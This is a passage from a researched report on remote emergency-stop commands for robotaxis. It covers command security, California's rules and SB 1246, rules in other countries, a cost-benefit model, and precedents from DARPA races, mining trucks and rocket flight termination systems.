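The most important protection is to limit what the command can do. If it can only request a minimal risk maneuver, someone who forges it can't steer the car, speed it up or cut its power on a bend. General Motors' OnStar service can similarly slow a stolen car to idle speed while leaving its brakes and steering working, according to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*.

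The car should also choose where to stop, since its sensors detect the traffic around it without a network delay. But the remote stop can then fail for the same reasons as a passenger's pull-over request. A company could add a second command that makes the car brake in its lane, with stricter rules on who may use it.

Authentication lets the car check who sent a command. The company's server attaches a digital signature, a code that only its secret key can produce. If the signed message contains the car's identity and the time, an attacker can't send it to a different car or reuse it the next day. The check takes a few milliseconds, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels 10 or 20 centimeters.

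A signature does not stop an insider who is logged in to the real system, as the man in Austin allegedly was. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) lists malicious insiders as a threat. Requiring two people to approve each order makes it harder for one person to misuse the command and gives the second a chance to notice a mistake.

Two-person approval is too slow for stopping a single speeding car, because finding a second person could take longer than the danger lasts. It makes more sense for fleet-wide orders, which can usually wait a few minutes and would do the most harm if they were wrong.

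Rate limits reduce the damage that one stolen password can do. If the system in Austin had allowed five cars an hour, disabling 100 would have taken 20 hours. But a real emergency may require hundreds of stops, as in the San Francisco blackout. A company could require a second approval for orders above the limit instead of refusing them. It could also restrict each order to a specified area, so that a mistake in San Francisco does not stop cars in Phoenix. If the danger spread beyond that area, staff would have to issue another order.

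A log records who stopped which car, when and why. It adds almost no delay and could have shown the dealership in Austin that its customers' cars did not have mechanical problems. However, a log helps only if somebody reads it, and a company may not volunteer its contents. Cruise did not point out the dragging to regulators, which is a reason to give regulators a copy of the log that the company can't alter.

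Some of the protections for buses would make a remote stop useless, because a stop command can't wait for an inspection as an update can. Ruter found a single route from outside to its Yutong bus's critical functions, so it can cut that route or hold back signals to inspect them first. Singapore allows only wired updates at the depot, and only after officials approve them, according to CNA's *LTA to conduct independent tests to ensure public buses cannot be controlled*.

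Isolation also has a security drawback. Singapore's acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, said that wireless updates are increasingly necessary to fix software weaknesses quickly. EY suggested removing a bus's SIM card as one way to disconnect functions if the risk rises, but Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* reports that this can disrupt the bus's other systems.

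### Who should control the command?

The robotaxi company, the police and the city each have a claim to control the stop command. The company can see through the car's cameras and knows what the car can do. But it has a commercial interest in keeping its service running. Police also can't rely on the company if it leaves them on hold, as Waymo did with a city dispatcher during the blackout.

A police officer at the scene may notice the danger first. A 2015 report by the research organization RAND for the US National Institute of Justice described hypothetical cases in which one officer gestures for a self-driving car to stop and another directs an empty car to move out of the way. The report briefly acknowledged risks to civil rights, privacy and security. The technology site Techdirt objected in *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* that this kind of access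 would attract hackers and expand surveillance.

Several Techdirt readers argued in the comments that police don't need a special command, because a self-driving car should pull over for lights and sirens anyway. A siren has the advantages that it works only nearby and everyone can see who is using it. But the car has to recognize the siren and respond correctly, and Elliot Slade's Waymo kept driving down the closed lane with a patrol car chasing it.

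Giving every officer the command would create many more passwords to steal. If 2,000 officers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of their password in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If only 20 supervisors had the command, the chance would be about 0.2 percent.

A city knows about roadworks, parades and floods, so it is better placed to close an area to driverless cars than to stop a particular car. It could publish the closure for every company to follow, without direct access to any car.

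For single cars, it is probably safest for police to request a stop and the company to send the command. California's law also gives the company the power to immobilize a car. This arrangement keeps the number of people with access small, but it requires a dedicated phone line that the company answers within seconds.

Some opponents worry less about hackers than about officials and employees who misuse the command against passengers. One Techdirt reader feared that police would stop every car in an area to catch one suspect. Another imagined an officer stopping a parent who was rushing a badly injured child to the hospital. Remote access could also help stalkers. Fortify Labs did not publish how it got into the BYD because abusers could use the technique to track or listen to their victims.

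Supporters can reply that police can already pull over human drivers, and that a remote stop is safer than a chase. But a traffic stop takes at least one officer per car, while a single remote order could stop hundreds of cars with little effort. Limiting the area and the number of cars an order can cover would address part of this worry, and courts could require a warrant when there is no immediate danger.

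The stop command should be separate from the door locks, the cabin cameras and the passenger's travel history. Tesla's remote staff can lock and unlock doors, and stopping a car while its doors are locked could trap a passenger. The passenger can leave when it is safe if the doors still open from inside, and has grounds to complain if the screen shows who ordered the stop and why. The car should also let the passenger call for help, so that someone with an injured child can ask to continue to the hospital.

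## What do the rules require?

California requires that driverless cars be able to stop themselves and that remote staff be able to stop them too. Its rules specify exactly how quickly a company must answer the phone, but leave unclear who should notice that a car is driving dangerously.

### Answering within 30 seconds

The main statute is section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code. The legislature passed it in 2024 in response to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. It took effect on July 1, 2026, and applies to vehicles that run with no human operator on board.

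Under the text published by FindLaw (2025), a company must run a free phone line for emergency officials, including police officers, firefighters and dispatchers, whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach an operator just as quickly. Heavy trucks need the phone line but not the voice device.

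The company must also "continuously monitor the status" of every car on the road. The statute does not define "status", so it may not require the company to watch for driving mistakes. The California DMV, which issues the permits, asks each company to describe what data it will monitor. A company might choose location, speed, battery charge, connection quality and reported faults. A car that drives down a closed lane without detecting its mistake could look normal on all five.

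### Must the operator have all three powers?

The statute requires the remote operator to be able to immobilize the car, allow an official to move it, or make it move as an official directs. The word "or" makes it unclear whether the operator needs all three powers or only one.

Both readings are possible. If a contract requires a hotel to be able to serve tea, coffee or juice, most guests would expect to choose among them, but the hotel's lawyer could argue that serving tea is enough. On the lenient reading, a company could comply without a remote stop, as long as its staff could move a car on request.

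The Assembly Transportation Committee's summary supports the stricter reading, at least for stopping. It lists the ability to immobilize a car separately from the two ways of moving it. However, the committee wrote that summary two years after the law passed, and a court would not have to follow it.

The DMV's final rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, repeat the "or", but a separate paragraph largely settles whether remote staff must be able to stop the car. It requires every remote assistant to be able to bring the car "to a controlled stop in its current travel path". The car must then be able to stay there without doing anything in autonomous mode. The same duty applies to remote drivers. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends both requirements to cars in commercial service.

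Remote staff must therefore have a stop command, whatever the "or" means. It is still unclear whether they must also have both ways of moving the car.

The statute and the DMV's rules also differ on who needs these powers. The statute requires the operator who answers the phone to have them. The DMV's permit conditions let "remote operations support personnel" answer, including customer support and dispatchers, and require only that the company have someone who can immobilize the car. A regulation cannot relax a statute, so the stricter version should prevail. The difference matters because a moving car keeps going while the agent looks for a colleague who can stop it.

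### What the remote stop has to do

The DMV's rules require only that staff be able to command a car to stop in its lane. This stop does not depend on the software finding a free shoulder, but it may leave the car in fast traffic. Staff can still tell the car to pull over when that is safer.

California now requires companies that use remote staff for driverless cars there to give those staff a command that stops the car. The sections of the rules on remote staff do not set a maximum time between the command and the stop, or describe when staff should use the command. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox described no such command in their letters to Senator Markey earlier in 2026.

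SAE treats remote assistance as help that lets a trip continue, which is an awkward fit for ordering a stop. The California DMV's definition also allows a remote assistant to alert the driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, so someone who orders a stop can be an assistant without becoming a remote driver.

A remote driver needs a DMV permit, three years with a valid license and a nearly clean driving record, while a remote assistant needs training and a valid license. According to the Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts, so the person who sends a stop command may be in another country.

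### What the automatic stop has to do

To test driverless cars in California, a company must describe how the driving system reaches a minimal risk condition, and how the car uses a failure mitigation strategy to make a controlled stop when the system can no longer do so. SAE says only that Level 4 vehicles "may" have such a strategy, so California's rule goes further than the SAE standard.

For commercial service, the California DMV also asks how the car will stop safely after a dangerous failure of the driving system. The answer must cover moving the car a safe distance from the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable" and the systems that keep the car going until it reaches a suitable place.

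The DMV's wording leaves unclear whether "practicable" depends only on the road or also on what a damaged driving system can still do. Bryant Walker Smith makes this distinction when he separates expected stops from attainable ones.

The rules also set no minimum success rate for automatic stops. The company describes its method, and the DMV decides whether the car as a whole poses an unreasonable risk. The DMV can therefore reject a poor design, but an outsider cannot tell from the rules how reliable an approved car's automatic stop is.

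This part of the rules does not clearly cover silent failures. The DMV describes a fallback as the response when a car leaves its operational design domain or has certain system failures, which it defines as malfunctions that prevent reliable driving. Software that works as designed but mistakes a closed lane for an open one has arguably not malfunctioned.

The DMV deals with such mistakes mainly before it grants a permit. A company applying for commercial service must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe. It must cover "functional safety", the subject of ISO 26262, and "safety of the intended function", the subject of ISO 21448. The company must also certify that it has a process for updating its maps as roads change, using reliable public information where appropriate. These requirements could prevent some silent failures, but they don't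 make a car stop during one.

### Lost connections, forged commands and passengers

The DMV requires a redundant communications network but does not specify what a car should do if the connection fails anyway. Each company has to describe its backups and what its driving system can do without a connection. One company could have its cars finish their trips and another could have them park after 30 seconds, if the DMV accepts the reasoning.

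A company must certify that its cars meet current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands", which presumably include forged stop orders. The permit conditions do not mention more specific protections suited to a stop command, such as two-person approval for large orders or limits on how many cars one account can stop.

The permit conditions require a robotaxi to let passengers talk to remote staff if something endangers them, but they do not require a stop button. A company could comply by providing a call button and a support agent, but Mike Johns in Phoenix and Tyler Crawford in Austin each waited several minutes for useful help from support.

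### Orders to clear an area

Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order a company's whole fleet out of an area. The statute calls this order an emergency geofencing message. It identifies the area by an address, an intersection or coordinates, and sets an initial duration that the official can extend. The company must, within two minutes, direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

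The company has two minutes to send the direction, but the statute sets no deadline for the last car to leave the area. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so more cars may drive into the area before the company tells them to avoid it.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), driverless cars already inside an area covered by an order must leave, and no others may enter. If cars violate the order, the company may face permit restrictions or suspension.

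These orders do not cover planned roadworks. The statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A lane closure scheduled weeks earlier does not fit that definition, so officials cannot rely on the orders to keep cars out of the kind of lane Waymo's cars entered. If an officer sees a car already speeding past road workers, the phone line is the better tool.

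Officials also have to prepare. Once they notify a company that they want to send such orders, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to give them the information they need. A city that first contacts a company after an earthquake may not get that information in time.

### How the DMV can restrict a fleet

Before April 2026, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to shut down the service completely, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee.

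The DMV can now impose such a cut. It can also limit a fleet's area, road types, hours or weather, or require a person in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before restricting a commercial permit, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before it could finish investigating. Waymo's freeway ban of November 2026 is a restriction of this general kind, because it closes one type of road and leaves the rest of the service running.

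The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem, and the DMV must agree once it is satisfied. The DMV's review removes a weakness of Waymo's voluntary halts in the spring and summer, when the company itself decided that its cars were ready to return.

The DMV can also impose an immediate suspension or restriction if the driving system is under an open federal recall. This rule lets the DMV act on a company's own admission of a defect without first building a case. But it could make companies more reluctant to file recalls, although federal law requires them to report safety defects.

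Police officers can add to the evidence by issuing a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the notice carries no fixed penalty and that police do not have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV may therefore have trouble checking that a company has handed over every notice.

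### What changes in July 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1246, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. Early drafts had much stronger requirements for manual controls than the final version.

The version of SB 1246 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April already included requirements for manual override systems (*SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). A later draft, summarized by the California State Assembly, would have required an override inside every commercial car that drives without a human. Technicians, emergency officials and tow operators could have used it to disable the car, put it in neutral or turn it off. Another draft, also summarized by the Assembly, would have let companies either fit the override or make sure that remote staff could put the car in neutral.

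The remote option remained for commercial cars without manual controls, such as Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), remote staff must be able to put such a car in neutral so that an official can move it, to make it move as the official directs, "or" to turn it off and keep it stationary. The legislature's earlier law used the same ambiguous "or".

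The digest mentions no general duty to fit an override. For cars that already have one, the 2024 law requires companies to give police and firefighters access to the override and train them to use it.

These powers are mostly useful for a car that has already stopped in the wrong place. Putting a moving car in neutral lets it roll on, and turning it off could disable the computers that steer it. For a car speeding through a work zone, the relevant power is the controlled stop in the DMV's rules.

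SB 1246 also responds to the problems that San Francisco had with Waymo's stalled cars in the 2025 blackout. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes the main duties:

- The company must acknowledge each order to clear an area within two minutes.
- It must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that can run at once.
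- It must send a local technician immediately after a crash, a blocked road or a request from an emergency official.
- If the whole fleet has an emergency or system failure, it must tell local authorities where its cars are and what condition they are in.

The second duty may not prevent another backlog, because "communications capacity" could mean only network connections. A company can have enough connections and still have too few people to answer requests.

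A city or county can sue for up to $10,000 for each car that blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. San Francisco's transportation authority counted at least three cars that obstructed responders in the blackout. Even if all three had passed the 30-minute threshold, the maximum penalty would have been $30,000. For a company of Waymo's size, the DMV's power to restrict its fleet is a much stronger incentive.

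The law also expands its definition of emergency officials to include public employees who direct traffic or enforce parking rules, who are often the first to see a stranded car. But with more people entitled to make requests, companies will have to verify more callers, and impostors will be able to pose as more kinds of officials.

Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a license valid in California. The digest does not apply these requirements to remote assistants, so a company could apparently have assistants abroad send stop commands.

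### Federal action

Federal regulators have focused mostly on driverless cars that get in the way of emergency crews. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about the "clear pattern" of interference that its head had warned of, citing cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. According to Legal 500, the agency called on developers to prioritize fixing these problems and mentioned its enforcement powers. The letter did not create a new rule.

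Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on August 3. The bill, H.R. 10033, would require a 24-hour hotline and standardized guides for emergency crews. NHTSA would have two years to issue a final rule setting minimum standards for how driverless cars support responders. According to Legal 500, the bill is unlikely to advance in the current Congress, but lawmakers might take it up in a larger transportation bill.

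The US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3. The strategy is not binding, but it announces an early step toward performance standards for automated driving systems. Such standards could eventually specify how well an automatic stop has to work, which California's rules do not.

The strategy also promises to modernize the federal vehicle safety standards. These standards affect what passengers can do, because California allows a car without a steering wheel or pedals into commercial service only if it meets them or has an exemption. If the new standards allow for cars without a brake pedal, regulators will have to decide whether passengers should have some other way to stop the car.

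### How other countries divide the task

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives the remote stop to a person called the technical supervisor. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the driving function during a trip and can approve maneuvers the car proposes, but does not have to watch the car constantly. The car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if it develops a relevant fault or loses its radio connection. California lets the company decide how the car responds to a lost connection.

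German law requires the supervisor to deactivate the driving function immediately when the car signals that this is necessary. That duty is clear and easy to check, but a car that does not detect its own mistake sends no signal.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, does more for passengers by requiring a way for them to request a minimal risk maneuver that stops the car. This is more or less a request to pull over, so it still depends on the driving software. A remote operator is optional, depending on the manufacturer's safety concept.

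China's draft national standard relies on the car's onboard systems when remote help fails. The UN regulation leaves open where the car should stop.

The table compares California's requirements with the closest rules or official actions elsewhere.

| Kind of stop | California | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | The company must describe how the car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it stops if the driving system cannot do this | Germany: the car must also stop by itself if it loses its connection |
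| Passenger stop | Passengers must be able to talk to remote staff | EU: passengers must be able to request a minimal risk maneuver |
| Remote stop | Staff must be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there | Germany: the technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the driving function |
| Fleet-wide stop | The company must direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes; the DMV can restrict the fleet | China: the government froze new permits after the Wuhan stoppage |

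Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to addressing silent failures. It sets up a licensing system for companies that run trips with nobody in charge on board. Regulations under the Act are to make these companies responsible for detecting problems during a trip as well as responding to them. A British operator could find it harder to excuse its staff's inaction by saying the car never asked for help. The effect depends on what the regulations count as adequate detection. If a company can comply by waiting for the car to report faults, it will still miss a closed lane that the car mistakes for an open one.

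## How much does a remote stop add to an automatic one?

If a car already stops itself when it detects a fault, a remote stop can help only with mistakes the car fails to detect. California requires a remote stop, but it may not prevent many accidents. Its value depends on how many of those undetected mistakes it would end in time, and how often it would stop a car that was driving safely.

### The strongest case for "unnecessary"

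A car can fail without detecting it. The usual argument against a remote stop, that a car stops by itself when it loses its sensors, does not cover these silent failures. A stronger argument is that a remote stop is not worth having even though they happen.

A remote stop adds almost nothing when a part of the car breaks. A monitor can detect a failed computer within about 40 milliseconds, and a backup steering motor or braking system takes over faster than any person could.

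That leaves errors of judgment, which often become dangerous too quickly for someone outside the car to intervene. The Uber car in Tempe hit the woman 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. The Cruise car began to drag its victim a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Even a drive down a closed freeway lane may be over before a police officer gets through to the company.

Somebody could steal the stop command or send it by mistake at any time, and one bad order could halt hundreds of cars in traffic. If the command rarely helps, the fleet may be safer without it. The company could instead spend the money on better software and close roads to its whole fleet when a danger lasts for hours.

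This argument is much better than the usual one because it doesn't require the fail-safe to be perfect. Whether it succeeds depends on numbers that companies have not published, but a simple model shows which of them matter most.

### A model of the benefit

The net benefit *B* of a remote stop, per million miles of driving, is

*B* = *s* × *n* × *a* × *c* × *H* − *f* × *h*

Here *s* is the number of silent failures, *n* is the chance that someone outside the car notices one, *a* is the chance that they then act in time, and *c* is the chance that the connection works. *H* is the harm that a successful stop avoids. The last term subtracts the harm of wrong or malicious stops, where *f* is their number and *h* is the harm each one does. The unit of harm is the harm done by an average silent failure, so *H* is 1 if the stop avoids all of that harm.

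The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is one silent failure per million miles, someone notices half of them, and that person acts in time in one case out of five. The connection works 98 percent of the time. The remote stop then ends

1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.098

silent failures per million miles, or about one in ten. If there are also 0.05 false stops per million miles, each a fifth as harmful as a silent failure, they cost 0.01. The net benefit is 0.088.

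A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have 100 silent failures. The remote stop would end about ten of them. It would also cause five false stops, which together do as much harm as one silent failure.

One silent failure per million miles is a plausible rate. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. If the average ride was five miles, its cars drove about 11 million miles with passengers during the 38 days of the spring freeway events, so the 13 events come to 1.2 per million miles. Including miles driven empty would lower this rate, while including other mistakes, such as those involving floods and school buses, would raise it. News reports mention no injuries in the 13 events, so a silent failure in this model means a dangerous event that usually isn't a crash.

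The model assumes that a stop avoids all the harm, which is optimistic because a car that halts halfway down a closed lane may already have passed some of the workers. If a stop avoids only half the harm on average, the net benefit falls to 0.039.

### Better fault detection and better judgment

Better detection of sensor faults would not change the 0.098 errors of judgment that the remote stop ends per million miles, because these silent failures happen while every sensor is working. Suppose sensors and computers also fail 20 times per million miles, and the car's checks detect 99 percent of those failures. Raising that to 99.9 percent would cut undetected faults from 0.2 to 0.02 per million miles. The car would be safer and outsiders would have slightly fewer hidden faults to deal with, but the remote stop would still end the same number of errors of judgment.

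Better driving software reduces the benefit of a remote stop. If the cars misjudged the road a tenth as often, the remote stop would end only 0.0098 failures per million miles, slightly less than the 0.01 needed to offset the harm from false stops. It would then have no net benefit unless the company had also reduced false stops.

A company that wants to do without a remote stop should therefore show that its cars rarely misjudge the road. Companies tend to explain why their cars are safe by describing backup computers and steering motors, but that is not evidence of how often the cars misjudge the road.

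### How much time outsiders have

The claim that outsiders have too little time is true of some dangers and false of others. Elliot Slade estimated that his Waymo spent 20 seconds in the closed lane. Suppose dangers last 20 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones are rare. The chance that a danger is still going on after *t* seconds is then

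*a* = e^(−*t*/20)

The table applies this to the delays worked out for the freeway events and a police officer's phone call. We keep the chance of noticing at one half to show the effect of speed alone.

| How the alarm reaches the company | Delay before braking | Chance the danger is still going on | Failures ended per million miles | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A police officer phones | 58 s | 6% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
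| The delay that matches the model | 32 s | 20% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| An automatic alert, but a worker must connect | 11 s | 58% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| A worker is already watching | 3 s | 86% | 0.42 | 0.41 |

A remote stop that depends on phone calls is nearly useless against dangers this short. With an automatic alert, such as one that goes off when a car enters a lane listed as closed, the same command would end about ten times as many failures.

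Real dangers probably vary more than this distribution allows. Many are over within five seconds, so only the car or a passenger with a direct stop button could act in time. Others last for minutes, as when a Waymo kept circling a parking lot in Phoenix, and a phone call is fast enough for those.

A fast remote stop doesn't help if nobody notices the danger. With the model's original numbers, the benefit disappears if outsiders notice only one silent failure in 20. Failures could easily be noticed that rarely when an empty car is on a quiet road at night, since Waymo's remote staff wait for the car to send a request for help.

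### One bad order

The model's false stops happen one at a time. A single forged or mistaken order could stop far more cars. Suppose it halts 1,000 moving cars, each stop again a fifth as harmful as a silent failure. The order does as much harm as 200 silent failures. For the fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, the remote stop has a net benefit of 8.8 failures a year, so the chance of a mass false stop that would cancel the gain is

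8.8 ÷ 200 = 4.4 percent a year

or about once in 23 years. If the stranded cars also blocked ambulances, and each did as much harm as a silent failure, a chance of 0.9 percent a year would be enough. But if the company's servers refused to stop more than 50 cars without a second person's approval, the figure would rise to 88 percent.

The real chance is unknown. The stoppage in Wuhan may have been an event of this kind, but accounts differ on whether anyone ordered it. One disputed case among a few young fleets is too little evidence to tell whether the risk is 1 percent a year or 10 percent.

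The comparison should include only the risk that the remote stop adds. Waymo can already tell a whole city's cars to pull over, as it did in the San Francisco blackout, and an attacker may reach the brakes through another connection, as researchers did with the Jeep. Dropping the command that stops a single car would remove neither danger. The security objection is a good reason to limit how many cars one order can stop, but a weaker reason to have no remote stop.

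### The rule for factory machines

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the standard for emergency stops on factory machines. It calls the stop a "complementary protective measure", which designers may not use as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. An earlier edition (ISO, 1996) made the same point, calling the stop a backup measure, for instance in case of failure.

Under this principle, a robotaxi company cannot use its remote stop to excuse poor driving software. Good safeguards don't make the emergency stop redundant either. The current standard exempts hand-held machines and machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk, but it has no exemption for machines that are good at detecting their own faults. ISO notes that an emergency can arise while a machine is operating normally. A silent failure can also arise during normal operation.

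ISO wrote its emergency stop standard for machinery, so it applies to robotaxis only by analogy, and a remote stop would not meet all of its requirements. An emergency stop must override every other function of the machine, but companies such as May Mobility let the car reject or delay a remote worker's advice. The stop must also create no additional hazards, and the person who presses the button should not have to consider what will happen next.

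That last requirement is reasonable for a conveyor belt, but a car stopped on a freeway could be hit from behind. If stopping in a fast lane would not reduce the risk, the standard's exemption applies, which gives opponents of remote stops a better argument than the one about sensors. The exemption is much harder to apply to a city street, where other drivers expect cars to stop.

### Robot races with a person behind every car

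Early driverless cars had remote stops because people did not trust them to drive safely. In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had issued the teams wireless stop units, which it owned and controlled. A crew followed each vehicle, and a command center tracked all the vehicles. Either could stop a vehicle if they saw danger developing.

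A truck built by a team with members from UCLA needed an automatic stop more than a remote one. Its computer ran out of memory, and its driving software shut down. The truck kept following its last command, which was to accelerate while turning slightly. Daily Bruin (2005) reported that the truck flew through the air as the judges tried to keep up. A heartbeat monitor that cut the throttle when the software stopped responding could have acted within a fraction of a second, while the crew in the chase vehicle first had to understand what was happening.

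*UF robot car, though not a winner, turns in exciting performance* (University of Florida, 2005) describes how Caltech's van suddenly turned right into a concrete barrier, knocked it over and began climbing an embankment toward a reserved area. An observer had a clearer role here, because anyone watching could see that the van was in the wrong place, even without knowing what had gone wrong inside it.

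In DARPA's 2007 race, 11 driverless cars shared the streets of a former air base with cars driven by people. A chase driver could "pause" a driverless car by radio and let it continue later, or "disable" it, which shut off the engine. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven collisions and close calls between driverless cars during the six-hour race.

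In one of them, a pause clearly prevented a collision. DARPA had paused a robot called Knight Rider just after it changed lanes, while another robot, Ben, was already merging into the same lane. DARPA paused Ben in time, but the first pause had helped create the danger.

Two other incidents involved the same pair of driverless cars, MIT's Talos and another called Caroline. In the first, Caroline turned across Talos's path. Talos began an emergency stop on its own, and DARPA also paused both cars. An hour later, Caroline was moving slowly toward Talos, but Talos's software treated Caroline as a stationary object. Talos tried to drive around it and braked too late, and DARPA paused the cars only after they had touched. This was a silent failure, and even a person following close behind didn't prevent the collision.

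The remote stop clearly worked in one of seven incidents, a modest result given that every car had its own observer. But the collisions happened at low speed, and chase drivers also paused cars to sort out traffic jams. The organizers had far more to gain from a remote stop than a robotaxi company does today. Each robot had to drive 60 miles, so together they covered at most 660 miles and had at least one incident per 94 miles. That is more than 10,000 times the rate of silent failures in the model.

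Waymo's cars make mistakes much less often than the cars of 2007 did, so it would be hard to justify a chase vehicle for each of them. The company has one remote worker on duty for about 43 cars. The remote stop therefore does less good than it did in 2007, because mistakes are rarer and outsiders are less likely to notice each one.

Contests for smaller robots still require remote stops. ELROB (2025), the rulebook for a European robot trial, covers a wireless emergency stop and one mounted on the vehicle. The rules of the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC) go further and require both kinds to work through hardware, not software. The judges hold the wireless stop, which must work from at least 100 feet away.

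A stop that bypasses the software suits a small, slow robot on a field, but on a freeway it would leave nobody to steer.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Driverless haul trucks have worked in surface mines for more than ten years. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites figures from BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, where the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 percent over the four years that spanned the trucks' introduction.

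The same mine also had a serious collision involving a driverless truck. According to PACE Today, a control room operator had programmed the truck to turn right. Checks for broken parts would not detect a dangerous instruction, so people still needed to be able to intervene, even with good automatic safeguards. WorkSafe WA (2025), the state's code of practice for such mines, covers the control of driverless machines and their particular risks.

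Some mines give people who enter the trucks' area a portable radio device that stops the trucks around them. This avoids most of the delays that a robotaxi company faces with a remote stop. The person holding the device is often the one in danger, so they have a strong reason to watch the trucks, and they don't have to phone anyone or identify a particular truck. The mine loses some production when a stop is needless, but a crash is unlikely because the mine controls who drives on its roads and can train those drivers to expect sudden stops.

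A similar device might help highway crews. If a crew noticed 80 percent of the cars that entered its closed lane and pressed the button within five seconds, the device would end about 61 percent of these events under the assumptions used above, compared with about 10 percent in the original model. Every crew would have a device that someone could steal, but a thief could not use it to stop a whole fleet if it worked only over a few hundred meters.

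### Why rocket ranges replaced the human

Rockets are the best precedent for doing without a remote stop. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each launch and could destroy the rocket by radio if it left its planned path. Because the signal took time to send, the officer had only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide (Mobility Engineering, *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*), and a hasty decision could destroy a good rocket.

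Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system, which decides on board whether to end the flight. UNOOSA (2019), a presentation hosted by the UN's space office, describes it as an independent, self-contained unit. It has redundant processors and navigation sensors, and it applies rules that engineers can configure. Launch sites save money because they no longer need distant radar and command stations.

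The main difference between the unit and a car's self-checks is that the unit tracks where the rocket is and where the debris would fall, while the self-checks look mostly at whether the car's parts work. If someone enters a wrong number in the guidance program and the rocket leaves its permitted corridor, the unit destroys it even though every part works.

The rocket's rule is also simple enough to write down before launch. The unit can apply it using only position and speed, while a robotaxi also has to recognize traffic cones and predict what other drivers will do. The officer relied largely on the same kind of data as the unit, so moving the decision on board lost little. A person looking through a robotaxi's cameras may recognize a work zone that the software has missed.

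Automatic termination can still go wrong. The Japanese company Space One has lost all three of its Kairos rockets. *3rd time’s the charm?* reports that the first flight, in March 2024, ended after five seconds when the termination system detected lower speed and thrust than expected. Adnkronos' *Kairos No. 3 Rocket Launch Ends in Failure* (2026) reports that the third ended about 69 seconds after liftoff on March 5, 2026, although the company said the rocket and its flight path had been fine.

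The third rocket's safety system had two channels, either of which could destroy the rocket. Static electricity probably reset the communication software in one channel and briefly cut its link to the device that sets off the first-stage explosive, according to sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026). The safety system treated this as a possible loss of its ability to destroy the rocket, so it destroyed the rocket immediately, and five satellites were lost.

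This was a false alarm, like the one that shut down Pony.ai's car in Fremont, but it followed from a deliberate design choice. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that systems for uncrewed rockets are generally designed more to ensure they can destroy the rocket than to stay inactive after a fault. That is sensible when a false alarm destroys only a rocket and its cargo. A robotaxi built on the same principle would stop in traffic whenever it could not confirm that a stop command would reach it.

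NASA sets different requirements for rockets with people on board. The system must tolerate at least one fault without destroying the vehicle. Designers must also allow for a delay so the crew can escape, and consider whether a person should be able to give commands or override the system.

Artemis II, which launched four astronauts toward the Moon on April 1, 2026, still used a destruct signal from the ground. About an hour and a half before liftoff, engineers were working on a problem with the equipment that communicates with the rocket's self-destruct system. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) explained that the launch would be "no-go" without assurance that the system would work, and engineers soon fixed the problem. The system also had NASA's time delay, which would have given the crew capsule time to get away.

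A robotaxi company could adopt the launch rule without the Kairos one. It could refuse to start a trip until the car confirmed that its stop link worked, because waiting at the curb is safe, but not require the car to stop in traffic if the link failed later.

### Do cars meet the same conditions?

Cars meet some of the conditions that made the human dispensable at rocket ranges, but mostly in special cases:

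| Condition at rocket ranges | Does a driverless car meet it? |
|---|---|
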